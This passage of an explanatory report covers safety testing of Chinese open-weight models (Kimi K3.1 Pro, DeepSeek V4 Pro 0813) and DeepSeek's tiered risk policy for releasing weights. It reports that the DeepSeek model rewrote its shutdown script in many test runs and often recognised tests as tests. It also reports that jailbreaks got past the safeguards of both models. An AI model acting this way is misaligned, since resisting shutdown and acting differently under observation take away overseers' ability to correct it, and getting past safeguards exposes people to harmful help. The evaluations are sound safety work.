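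Britain's AI Security Institute later tested how much ability remained, and reported on 8 December that K3.1 Pro had performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July, K3 had reached step 17 of 32 on average on an older simulated network, well behind the best American models, which reached 28.5.

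The result shows that K3.1 Pro was not a weak hacker, despite what the October announcement might have suggested. Moonshot's cuts may still have worked, because a version trained on the missing data might have done even better. Breaking into a network also takes planning, patience and general skill with computers, which improve when a company trains a model to be a better coding agent.

The cuts Moonshot announced concerned hacking, and it is not known to have done anything similar for biology, the subject of Mindgard's more alarming finding. A company could filter detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of its training data in much the same way, as the framework of September 2025 recommended, though this would make the model somewhat less useful in medicine and research. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test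 by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but on up to 99.4% when the testers attacked its safeguards.

### Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model

DeepSeek instead paid an outside organisation to look for problems. Concordia AI, the Beijing group that had written voluntary guidance for frontier developers with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published the results on 26 November. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance but had no part in designing the tests and no right to revise or veto the findings.

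The testers evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran it with and without service filters and compared it with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own predecessor.

The most widely reported figures come from tests in which the model had the opportunity to prevent its own shutdown. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. These figures measure a form of loss of control, not how often the model would help someone make a weapon. Concordia AI adds that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, so its behaviour in ordinary use could differ from both figures.

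The biology results are more relevant for comparison with the Kimi case. V4 Pro 0813 beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks. Concordia AI thought the model could help people who lack the relevant knowledge with tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Both tasks have legitimate uses, so a developer cannot just remove all the knowledge behind them.

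The testers then attacked the model with jailbreaks that they adapted as they went. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most of all in biology. This suggests that guardrails can reduce misuse of DeepSeek's website, but downloaded copies of the model come without them.

Concordia AI advises Chinese developers as well as testing their models, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with them. Still, it published results that embarrass its client and compared the model with named competitors. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had mostly avoided naming competitors in its own tests. Concordia's testers worked through DeepSeek's programming interface, so they could observe the model without guardrails but not what happens when somebody retrains the weights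 to remove its refusals.

### What DeepSeek's policy requires

A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks in the transparency section of its website. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) relays the company's description of the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing such risks throughout a model's life. It covers four areas:

- cyberattacks;
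- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale;
- loss of control.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's risk management policy. DeepSeek argues that the danger a model poses depends on its abilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and where people deploy it. A model that can deceive people, for example, poses a different risk from one that also tends to do so. The company therefore tests what a model can do, what it is inclined to do and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

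DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model on its own service and whether to publish the weights. Approval for the website or API does not cover downloads, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with the service filters switched off. Testing with the filters on would have made V4 Pro 0813 look much safer than its downloaded copies are.

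DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model of the time and with the leading closed-weight models.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek also analyses how close the risk comes to a red line, applies strict safeguards and gets the ethics committee's approval |
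| L3 | equal to or above the leading closed models | the analysis must also show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the categories in the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory for its red lines. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

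The AI ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the tiers apply to DeepSeek's own unreleased models, so the policy does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

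### An imaginary model and biological risk

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and tests its knowledge of dangerous biology on a scale from 0 to 100. The best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model 80. These numbers are invented, and a real assessment would combine several tests.

If the new model scores 50, it falls into L1. DeepSeek still has to run its safety assessment with the filters off. If the model passes, the company can publish the weights without going to the ethics committee, at least as far as biology is concerned.

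At 70 the model is in L2, because it would give downloaders more help than any model they can already get. DeepSeek has to work out what a malicious user could do with the model and compare that with the red line. To reduce the risk, DeepSeek has to use measures that stay with the weights, such as filtering the training data or strengthening the refusals. The committee then approves the release or stops it.

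A score of 85 puts the model in L3. Suppose the analysis finds that the model could guide a moderately skilled person past several of the hardest steps in producing a pathogen, and that the remaining risk is just below the red line. DeepSeek should then withhold the weights because the margin is so small. It could train another version with less knowledge of pathogens, test it, and release that version's weights if the margin had grown. Meanwhile, it could offer the stronger version on its website if the hosted service, with its filters on, passed its separate assessment.

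Testing a model with the service filters switched off shows how it behaves for someone who downloads it and runs it unchanged. A hostile user would also try jailbreaks or retrain the model to stop refusing. An assessment that counts refusals as protection without testing them against jailbreaks and retraining could find a comfortable safety margin when there is none.

### A bar that moves

These imaginary models can drop a tier as other models improve, even if they don't change themselves. Suppose that six months later another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 75, and the best closed model reaches 95. The model that scored 70 moves from L2 to L1, and the one that scored 85 moves from L3 to L2, although neither has become less useful to someone planning an attack. DeepSeek's own releases have the same effect. Once it has published the model that scores 70, its next model can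 score 69 and count as L1.

For hacking, a model could change levels quickly. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At that pace, the best open-weight model would match today's best closed models in about half a year. DeepSeek could then publish a model of that ability under the rules for L2, and soon afterwards under those for L1.

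A good argument for the relative bar is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives researchers and small companies of something useful. An absolute limit set in 2024 might also look absurd by now, either because the abilities it covered proved harmless or because every model had exceeded it.

But the argument works best for a single release. If several companies each go slightly beyond the best open model, and each points to the others when it publishes its next one, together they can release models far more dangerous than any of them would have approved in one step. Two models with equal knowledge can also differ greatly in how easily users get past their refusals. The red lines are supposed to limit the gradual increase in danger across releases, since they stay the same when a competitor publishes a model, but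 DeepSeek requires the additional red-line analysis only from L2 upwards.

Concordia AI judged the dangerous abilities of V4 Pro 0813 to be below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas. By that comparison, the model would fall into L1 in all of them, even though it rewrote shutdown scripts and lost much of its safety score under attack. The tier alone would give DeepSeek no reason to hold such a model back, but DeepSeek could still do so if the model failed the basic assessment.

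The upper bar is also hard to measure, because DeepSeek can usually test its competitors' closed models only through their public services, where refusals and filters hide some of the information about pathogens that the models could provide. If DeepSeek sets the bar by the answers it gets, the bar will be too low and more of its own models will count as L3, although this would at least be an error on the side of caution.

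DeepSeek also judges its own work. The committee includes people responsible for models, products and operations, who have reasons to want a release, and no outsider is known to have a vote. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Concordia AI's evaluation is some evidence that DeepSeek will accept unwelcome findings. The evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek committed to commissioning a similar test before each important release, early enough to act on the results.

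Only the 12-page summary is public, and DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally. Outsiders could estimate a new model's tier by comparing test scores, and they could object if DeepSeek released an apparent L3 model without explanation. They could not check the size of the margin or how the company had calculated it. DeepSeek has a fair reason to withhold some details about biology, since a precise list of a model's capabilities would interest people who might misuse it. That reason doesn't apply to the tier, the committee's decision or the name of any outside evaluator.

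Even with these weaknesses, the policy goes further than anything the chatbot standard requires. Under a similar policy, Moonshot would have had to test for biological risk, without filters, before publishing the weights of either model that Mindgard jailbroke.

### DeepSeek's case for open weights

DeepSeek presents these conditions as a way to continue publishing weights. It argues that open models speed up academic research and economic innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and strengthen society's overall defences. The company mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell its models with few restrictions.

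CAISI's tests of R1-0528, which anyone can repeat, support the argument about inspection. The argument about defence depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, the same model can help both attackers and defenders find a flaw, and a repair can reach millions of computers within days. Hugging Face, for example, used an open Chinese model to investigate the July break-in. Defenders have fewer advantages in biology. An open model may help scientists design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, which takes months at best. DeepSeek's policy assesses the four risks separately, so it could publish a model that is strong in one area and hold back one that is equally strong in another. It would be reasonable to demand a wider margin for biology than for hacking.

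### Stated reasons, and a missing link to Kimi

No public evidence connects any of these steps to Mindgard's jailbreak. The reported reasons for the export draft are national security and preventing the loss of core technology. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), another Reuters report, describes Moonshot's cuts as coming amid growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. Mindgard's warning about cyberattacks concerned access to the computers behind K2.6, not the model's skill at writing exploits, which Moonshot reduced.

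DeepSeek says it adopted the policy because models have become much more capable and more and more research finds signs of systemic risk in them. Liu compares the policy with OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, but does not mention Kimi's jailbreak or any instruction from the authorities.

No official order is publicly known. DeepSeek calls its policy internal, and Moonshot presented its cuts as its own decision. However, Chinese regulators often speak to companies in private, so a request from them might leave no public record. The name of DeepSeek's ethics committee resembles that of the review committees in the trial measures on AI ethics that China issued in April, so the committee may also be meant to satisfy those measures. That would explain why DeepSeek has the committee, but not why it gave the committee power over open weights.
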